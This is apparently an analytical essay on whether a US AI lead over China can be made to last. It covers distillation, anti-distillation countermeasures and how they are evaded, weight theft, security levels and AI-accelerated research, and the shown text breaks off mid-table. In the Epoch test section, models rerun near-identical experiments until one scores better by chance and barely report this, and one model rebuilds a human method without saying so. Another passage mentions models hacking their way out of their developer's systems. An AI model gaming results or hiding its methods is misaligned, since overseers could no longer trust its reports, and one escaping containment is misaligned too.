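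According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, IFP's estimate starts from compute. The top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, an advantage of that size should give a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used the limited evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments with models trained on R1's outputs, to estimate that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months.

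A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings. The estimate assumes each doubling is worth 3.25 months, which gives an expected lead of 13 months. In general, the expected lead is d × log₂ r, where r is the advantage and d is the number of months each doubling is worth. Recovering 6.5 months through distillation is equivalent to gaining two doublings, so 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining lead of 6.5 months is close to the measured gap.

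The agreement depends on the inputs, and IFP itself has used different ones. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an IFP report published in August, puts the American compute advantage at about tenfold and the current lead at about eight months. Stopping distillation might add another seven months, according to an unnamed American industry estimate cited in the report. That makes 15 months from a tenfold advantage, or about 4.5 months per doubling. At 3.25 months per doubling, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of less than 11 months, so distillation could be shortening the lead by only about three months.

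Other analysts disagree about the size of the compute advantage and how long a lead it should produce. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the American compute advantage at nine to one. Astral Codex Ten (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. The last column of the next table subtracts a measured gap of 6.5 months from each expected lead.

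| Compute advantage | Months per doubling | Expected lead in months | Months left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (IFP) | 3.25 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 10 to 1 (Fist and colleagues), at IFP's rate | 3.25 | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| 9 to 1 (Parrack), at IFP's rate | 3.25 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| 10 to 1 (Astral Codex Ten) | 3.6 to 7.2 | 12 to 24 | 5.5 to 17.5 |

Distillation is only one possible explanation for the months in the last column. Chinese labs may use their chips more efficiently, copy published ideas, or tune their models to benchmarks so that they look closer than they are. American companies also hold models back before release. ChinaTalk estimates that this adds about two months to the real lead, which would take two months off every figure in the last column. The two-year conversion looks too high, because it would require Chinese labs to make up nearly 18 months by these means. With the lower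 conversion rates, distillation shortens the lead by about two to seven months.

IFP used experiments to estimate the effect of distillation separately, rather than attributing the whole difference to it. But DeepSeek's student models were much smaller than the models that now compete near the frontier, and mathematics tests are well suited to distillation. Fist and colleagues point out that the smaller a student is relative to its teacher, the less it gains, so the effect may change as both grow.

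Measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and CNAS estimates that such training costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation helped either. Chinese models are relatively strong in programming and science and weaker on abstract puzzles, but this might be because programming and science are easier to distill or because Chinese companies put their limited resources into skills that sell.

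Saif Khan estimates in Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. He is also an author of IFP's August report, so his estimate is not independent confirmation.

### The case that distillation is oversold

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, thinks that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese labs very much. He accepts that distillation is useful, and says that Zyphra does it too, but he regards it as a cheap substitute for data that Chinese labs could get elsewhere. American labs pay companies such as Scale and Mercor to have human experts solve problems and write down their reasoning, so in a sense they distill people. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, but its labs prefer to query models because hiring people is slow and expensive.

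His second argument is that distilled examples mostly give a model a start, and the large gains come afterward from reinforcement learning. At that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's solutions are of little use. The bottlenecks are building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on, grading its answers reliably and keeping a large training system running properly. A lab has to solve these problems for itself.

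Millidge thinks a lab doesn't even need the leader's outputs to get started. It can have its model attempt each problem many times, train on the successful answers, and repeat. DeepSeek trained the first version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone.

This is a strong argument that Chinese progress would continue without distillation, but a weaker one that the lead would stay the same. Millidge concedes that the alternative wastes some compute, which is Chinese labs' scarcest resource. American models also sometimes help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that labs used Claude to generate tasks for it, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers.

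Lambert reached a similar view in February, after going through Anthropic's figures. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much, and that it was very unlikely the grading had fed directly into a reinforcement learning run. The other two companies' exchanges contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each (the word fragments that models read and write), or between 150 and 400 billion in total. Lambert thought that much text could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, contained about 20 billion tokens.

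Lambert still doubted that distillation was a crucial factor, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months. Some teacher models unexpectedly make their students worse, so a lab has to research which outputs help. The benefit can be very large for a skill that the follower has no training system for, and small where several models are already good. But he also described buying access to a strong model as a way to get more compute without owning chips, which is close to how IFP treats it in its estimate.

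Lambert was judging 16 million exchanges. At the same number of tokens per exchange, 180 million exchanges would contain 1.8 to 4.5 trillion tokens. Many of those tokens may be repetitive or of little use for training, but distillation at that scale is harder to call a side project. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to put this much effort into something that didn't work. That is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but because it is cheap, it could be worth doing even if it saved only a few weeks.

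### ByteDance stops

In July, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, told its AI division to stop distilling models from outside the company. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two reported reasons. According to The Information, ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying Claude would "at best, allow us to continually close the gap" and would hardly ever put ByteDance ahead.

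The ban supports both sides, although people cite it as a point against distillation. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because of the ban, which implies that he thought distillation made a difference. He thought distillation could shorten the American lead but was unlikely to give ByteDance a lead of its own.

ByteDance can wait because its other businesses make money. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argued that independent labs distill because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use their parent company's data. This fits ByteDance, but Anthropic later attributed the largest distillation campaign against its models to Alibaba, which has as much data from other businesses as almost any company.

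### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defenses in the autumn. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses because they look like distillation. The company says the new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent and may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 percent.

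Cutting 180 million exchanges by 90 percent would leave 18 million, slightly more than the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.8 million, still more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1, though a frontier model needs far more. Some of the apparent drop may also come from distillers who have become harder to spot, since Anthropic can't count collection it doesn't detect.

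Anthropic itself expects people to find ways around the new safeguards. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill, even if they make distillation more expensive or the resulting models worse. Followers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which filtering out suspicious accounts would not prevent.

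Hiding the reasoning works best when the answer reveals little about it, as with a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. It works less well for programming because, as ChinaTalk explains, the customer's computer has to receive the model's code and commands, so its actions remain visible. A follower can test the code, keep what works and do its own reinforcement learning afterward. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

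If the countermeasures hold and IFP is right, the gap should widen by several months as Chinese labs use up the data they already have. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is already having trouble with the new restrictions. But the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so if the gap does widen, it will be unclear whether the countermeasures or the rental rules caused it.

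### Drafting and the choice of what to release

Distillation is the best-documented form of drafting, which means gaining an advantage by following close behind a leader. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting overall is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months to China. Drafting also includes using efficiency improvements that American labs have already shown to work, and buying training data late. Frontier labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply months later. Of two otherwise identical labs, the one that waited could get the same training for perhaps a tenth of the price and spend the savings elsewhere.

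Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so the leader's releases largely determine what followers can copy. MiniMax was partway through its distillation campaign when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours it moved nearly half its traffic to that model. According to Infobae, Z.ai first tried to obtain the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, but found its protections too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

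As a simplification, suppose the leader keeps a new model to itself for R months, a follower then needs K months to collect its outputs and train on them, and the follower could match the model without distillation in N months. The leader's advantage lasts for R + K months or N months, whichever is shorter. If K is 6 and N is 13, releasing the model at once gives the leader a six-month lead, and waiting three months gives it nine. Waiting more than seven months adds nothing, because the follower will match the model without distillation by month 13.

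Real followers would also distill the leader's older models in the meantime, which would shorten N. Withholding a model also doesn't stop followers from buying the cheaper datasets, which suppliers sell whether or not the leader has released anything. The leader also loses sales income by withholding a model, which was Christiano's objection to hoarding.

Hindustan Times compares Chinese labs to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Lambert thinks "never" is too strong. Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. A model trained on another's outputs can pass it if the developer improves the new model further while the original stays the same. If the leader keeps releasing better models, a follower would have to improve its own faster than the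 leader does, usually with fewer chips.

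## What do leaks, theft and staff moves do to a lead?

Theft of a model's weights can erase a lead immediately, but the leader regains it within months if it keeps training better models. Stolen methods take more time to use but can reduce a lead for much longer, provided the thief has enough compute. Withholding a model protects it from distillation but not from thieves or departing employees. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights, but that is weak evidence that none has happened.

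### Weights, methods and people

RAND calls model weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work because they result from all its spending on data, compute and research. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that a rival that steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The rival can also see the model's hidden reasoning and so distill the model as thoroughly as it likes. But weights don't come with the training code, the data or a record of what the developer tried, so the thief can't simply repeat the process to make the next model.

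A rival that obtains the leader's methods and code, including its training programs, data preparation recipes and experimental results, learns how to build a similar model but still has to train its own.

Employees also know things that nobody writes down, such as which promising ideas failed and how to tell that a training run is going wrong. They can adapt this knowledge to a new employer's systems, and their old employer can't delete it, although it starts to go out of date on the day they leave.

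Suppose a rival is six months behind the leading company and both improve at the same steady pace. In month 0 the rival steals either the weights of the leader's newest model or the methods used to build it. The rival has as much compute as the leader and needs three months to train a model. The table shows how many months the rival's best model is behind the leader's.

| Months after the theft | No theft | Theft of weights | Theft of methods |
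|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The rival that steals the weights matches the leader at once, but its own research is still six months behind. The stolen model remains its best until month 6, when its own models catch up and the theft stops helping. The rival that steals the methods gets no benefit for three months, but then stays only three months behind for as long as it can improve on those methods at the leader's pace. Without enough compute to use them, it would stay about six months behind. With the weights, the methods and enough compute, it would match the leader at once and never fall more than three months behind.

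A real thief could also train the stolen model further or use it to speed up its own research, so the benefit would probably last longer than the table shows. The gap reopens only because the leader keeps advancing. If the leader stops for safety work on the day of the theft, the thief stays level with it, and the leader has no lead to use for caution.

### The cases that are known

In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them on the forum 4chan. The leak gave many people a capable model, and hobbyists soon had versions running on laptops. But it did not threaten the lead of OpenAI, which released the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak.

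The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its customers released a compressed copy of a Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and said the model was an old one. In both cases, the company had given its weights to outsiders, and it took only one of them to make the weights public. Neither company seems to have been hacked.

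The best-documented theft of methods was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Beginning in May 2022, Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account while starting a company in China. Ding avoided detection by pasting text into a notes program and saving it as PDFs, and Google did not discover the copying until December 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Data center plans are of little use to anyone who can't build a data center, and there is no public evidence that the files improved a rival's models.

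In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details from employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company told its staff and board but not the public, which found out about the breach from a newspaper in July 2024.

Anthropic had two smaller incidents in 2026. In March it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. Competitors could study how the program gives a model tools and instructions, but they didn't get the model. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key for using its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained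 the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

None of these cases is known to have changed who was ahead, but they are a poor sample because careless thieves are more likely to be detected than competent ones.

### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

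| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Even Level 5 security does not guarantee protection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for implementing it, describes defenses that could "plausibly" defeat attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known.

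Nevo and colleagues (RAND, 2024) identified 38 ways of attacking a developer, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. The chance of success depends heavily on the attacker. For example, they estimated that an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states have a better than 80 percent chance. They recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and setting up programs to catch disloyal insiders. None of their main recommendations was widely in use in 2024, although developers could have carried out all of them within a year.

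The latest public assessment suggests that the leading labs are still far from Level 5. The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below Level 3 (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that neither company fully meets even Level 3, according to Ynet.

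Anthropic's own account makes theft believable. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, says Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can stop such attackers. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing security Level 2 and moving into Level 3.

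If these assessments are right, a lab's lead over China lasts partly because China's intelligence services have not made a successful effort to end it, or have not visibly used what they took.

Preventing theft is also getting harder. Anthropic expects attackers' abilities to improve faster than defenses as models get better at hacking, and it keeps adding data centers whose operators vary in the quality of their security. It also expects that blocking distillation will make theft more attractive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the company's own models hacking their way out among the risks it now has to manage. All this counts against Kokotajlo's expectation that leaks would speed up much less than research.

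The large size of model weights helps defenders. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying the model over the network takes more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice the theft. Anthropic uses limits of this kind and also requires two people to approve access to weights. Neither measure does much to stop someone from passing on an idea that can be explained in one sentence.

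### People who move and people who talk

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had been in charge of research, and started the company in 2021. They needed years and a great deal of money to catch up, but their move shows that the people who built a leader's lead can leave and end up running its closest rival.

California makes it easy for employees to join a competitor, because its courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that forbid it. Employers can still sue over stolen secrets. In 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's engineers to obtain confidential information, which OpenAI denied. A lawsuit like this shows that a company is worried about losing secrets, but doesn't prove that it has lost any.

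Informal talk is even harder to trace. ChinaTalk lists ideas that spread from San Francisco house parties as one way Chinese labs benefit from following American ones. But the people at those parties mostly work for American companies. Ho's essay for Epoch AI suggests that ideas spreading between neighboring firms probably help the well-funded labs around San Francisco most. This may be one reason leads among American labs are so short.

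Pay and prestige have mostly drawn researchers towards the leader, the United States, rather than China. Ho estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that a growing number stay in China to work. Researchers who return to China can also bring years of experience with them, even if they copy no files.

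Nobody has measured how many months of a lead are lost through staff moves and conversation. A researcher usually joins a lab around the same time as the lab gets new chips, reads newly published papers and makes its own discoveries, so even the lab may not know how much difference that person made.

### Why the absence of known thefts proves little

A state that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet, because the victim would change its defenses if it knew. The victim might not notice the theft. Google took 19 months to discover what Ding was doing, and Anthropic learned about its contractors from an outsider. A company that does notice a breach may decide not to disclose it, as OpenAI did in 2023.

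Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen frontier weights, and a 20 percent chance that the public would hear about such a theft if it had happened. Hearing nothing should then lower their estimate of the chance of theft only to about 26 percent.

Benchmark scores can partly show whether a model has been stolen. If a Chinese company were openly selling a stolen copy of the best American model, the measured gap of four to ten months would have closed. But an intelligence agency could use a stolen model for hacking or weapons research without submitting it to a benchmark.

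### What secrecy would cost

To keep its lead secret, a project would have to store its weights on a few isolated machines, give very few employees access to them and check its suppliers. It would also have to publish nothing about its methods and tell each team only what it needs to know, which would make it harder for researchers to learn from one another's failures. The project would also need to screen applicants closely. Anthropic warned in its October filing to sell shares that spies might apply for jobs under false identities and that outsiders might pressure its employees into sharing data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But refusing to hire anyone with ties to China would exclude a large share of the best researchers.

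Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much tightening security can slow a developer down. In April it began a company-wide effort to improve its defenses. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams did not finish until early summer. The changes included reducing the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights, and blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default.

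On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on advancing the frontier. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) says Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is too slow.

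Outsiders can't check how much the security work delayed Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that its products kept coming out on time. Some of the delay was also for alignment work, so security alone may have accounted for less than six weeks. But Anthropic still didn't claim it could stop a determined state, and reaching Level 5 would presumably cause a much longer delay.

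Six weeks would be a modest sacrifice to protect a six-month lead over China. If a theft would wipe out that lead just when it mattered most, a delay that lowered the chance of theft by more than 25 percentage points would, on average, save more of the lead than it used up. But Anthropic's closest rivals are American, and Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that Amodei himself called six weeks significant in an industry where the top American companies are often only a few months apart. A lab that is alone in improving its security therefore loses ground to its American competitors to protect its lead over China. If all of them had to meet the same standard, each would lose much less ground to the others.

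## Could AI that does AI research turn a short lead into a decisive one?

If AI speeds up AI research enough, a lead of a few months can become a very large gap in capability. This is the strongest argument left for the decisive strategic advantage assumption, because it doesn't require any project to outpace the rest of the world or to lengthen its lead in time. The pace of progress at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled over the past year, mostly because of AI. A doubling is probably far too little to make a lead of a few months decisive, but forecasters disagree about how much faster progress will get. The leader would also have to turn its better AI into power over its own government and over its rivals, some of which are backed by nuclear-armed states.

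### How a six-month lead can triple

Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to triple the pace of its research. The follower, still working at the old pace, takes six months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 18 months. The follower's research then triples in pace too, so the gap stops growing, but it has already widened from six months of progress at the old pace to 18.

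Copying from the leader makes the gap smaller than it would otherwise be. If copying lets the follower reach the same point in four months, the leader will by then have made 12 months of progress at the old pace, and the gap will stay at 12 months.

The table measures progress in months at the old pace, starting from the point where research speeds up.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower without drafting | Gap | Follower with drafting | Gap |
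|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | −2 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 24 | 12 |

In general, if the follower needs t months to reach that point and research then goes m times as fast, the gap settles at m × t months of progress at the old pace. It grows again whenever research speeds up further. If better AI later raises the pace to ten times the old one and the follower is still six months behind, the gap will reach 60 months.

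The leader only has to be somewhat ahead when progress becomes steep. It doesn't have to hoard ideas for years, as it does in Kokotajlo's model. Christiano's observation that slightly worse AIs will already exist is also less reassuring if an AI six months behind the leader's is much worse.

But the larger gap doesn't give the leader more time. If the leader stops for safety work when the gap is 18 months, a follower whose research has also tripled in pace will catch up in six months. A cautious leader gains only if its AI also speeds up safety research, or if the leader uses its temporary superiority to stop the follower.

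### Has research begun to speed up?

AI companies say that AI is already speeding up AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The length of the tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven months. *When AI builds itself* still treats agents that build and train their own successors as a future stage.

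The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. From August to October 2026, its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 Anthropic staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

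The central estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models, was 1.7.

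METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Eighty percent of a doubling would mean AI alone has raised the pace to between 1.7 and 1.8 times the old one, depending on how one divides the increase.

These numbers could easily be wrong. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. The drop to 1.4 may mean that part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration was catching up with its rivals, which was also the problem with Anthropic's chart of Mythos Preview. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own caveats. The index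 measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

In informal polls, employees using the best internal model reported far larger gains, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a twelvefold gain in individual productivity doesn't speed up the whole company twelvefold.

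Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster. So outsiders have to trust METR's judgment more than they would like. But the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks its rivals could copy some of what has made its research faster.

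METR's second report that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that outsiders had been underestimating the change. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

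The pace of AI progress has doubled once before, without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates that acceleration to April 2024 and connects it with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline begins at about the same time, so the new doubling comes on top of the old one. The earlier acceleration didn't give anyone a decisive lead. A speed-up that comes from a method spreads as the method does, and rivals soon had reasoning models too.

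### Assistants and researchers

An AI can make human researchers much faster and still be unable to replace them. In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do AI research on its own. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on it or had access to the internet.

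On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. After correcting for this and leaving out gains from outside the task's rules, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, though their own reasoning indicated that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and GPT-5.6 Sol not at all, so people had to check everything.

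Newer models were probably trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so, but it didn't match the original result. Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to build the method after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

This is compatible with METR's result. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar pattern at OpenAI. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of agents working alone rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs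 but only 35 percent at launching them.

There is good evidence that AI assistance can double the pace of research, but the much larger speedups in the compounding argument probably require AI that can do whole research projects. Epoch's test provides little evidence about how far off such AI is, because it covers only one project and its main models are already outdated.

### How fast could it get?

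Forecasters who follow the subject closely give very different answers. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the podcast episode notes *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes how METR's assessment led several people to shorten their forecasts. Christiano gave one of the most alarming forecasts, which Patel summarizes in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

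| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | AIs better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion, before 2029 | About 20 percent |
| Kokotajlo | The same | More than 50 percent |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can fully automate AI research, in 2027 | Under 50 percent, but not far under |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, within a year, if nobody slows down | One in three |

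Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities don't differ hugely and that society needs a plan either way. Christiano's forecast is striking because he made the best-known argument for gradual takeoff. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

Some of the shorter forecasts extrapolate from trends. Mowshowitz quotes one by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Small errors in the estimated acceleration change such dates a lot. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so informed people have recently been too conservative.

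None of these figures is the chance that one project wins. Two labs could go through an intelligence explosion a few weeks apart without either ever dominating the other, and a forecast of rapid progress would still be right.

### Experiments, chips and harder ideas

Researchers have to test a new idea before they can use it, and testing takes chips and time. As the breakdown of OpenAI's spending showed, frontier labs use far more compute for experiments and other research than for the final training of released models. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

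If AI makes a share p of research work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole goes 1 / (1 − p + p/s) times as fast. If half of the work is waiting for experiments, research can never go more than twice as fast, however good the AI becomes. On Anthropic's figures, a twelvefold gain in people's own work would double the company's pace only if that work were about 55 percent of the total. Even infinitely fast AI would then raise the overall pace to only 2.2 times the original.

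People who expect faster progress reply that p isn't fixed. AI can take over more of the work, choose better experiments, and make software more efficient so that each chip can run more experiments. METR looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no significant evidence that any would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is.

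OpenAI surveyed its researchers on what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. Agents are evidently very valuable to them, but the typical researcher would still rather lose the agents than half of the team's compute.

If chips are the main limit, an intelligence explosion is less likely, but a leader with more chips than its rivals has a more secure advantage. Epoch AI made this point in April, describing the gains from automated research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. A lab with more compute can run more copies of the best AI to do its research, so its advantage in capability could grow even if its advantage in compute stayed the same. This matters much more for the American lead over China than for competition between American labs with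 similar budgets.

Discoveries may also get harder as the easy ones run out. Whether research accelerates depends on whether AI speeds it up more than this slows it down. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, each doubling makes research twice as fast, and each new doubling needs k times as much work as the one before. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the last.

| Extra work for each doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
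|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.5 | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| k = 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| k = 3 | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

Progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it if k is below 2, but slows down if k is above 2, even with AI doing the research. Nobody knows the value of k. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but we can't tell from one year of faster progress how hard later discoveries will be.

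Even with diminishing returns, a large gap could open for a while. Suppose the leader's research triples in pace for a year and then slows down, and the follower goes through the same burst six months later. The leader would be far ahead during its burst, but the follower would then close most of the distance. A leader that wanted to use its advantage would therefore have to act during the burst, which would leave little time for caution.

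### When followers have the same tools

Other labs are automating their research too, as OpenAI's figures show. This is consistent with the worked example, in which the follower automates as fully as the leader but later. But it matters if followers can benefit from automation sooner than their own progress would allow, most easily by using the leader's AI.

Suppose again that the leader is six months ahead and that an AI triples the pace of its research. The leader releases that AI after R months, and the follower can afford to use it just as heavily. If R is no more than six, the gap settles at 6 + 2R months of progress at the old pace. Both labs now work at triple pace, so the lead in time is a third of that.

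| Leader releases its AI after | Final gap in old-pace progress | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 months | 2 months |
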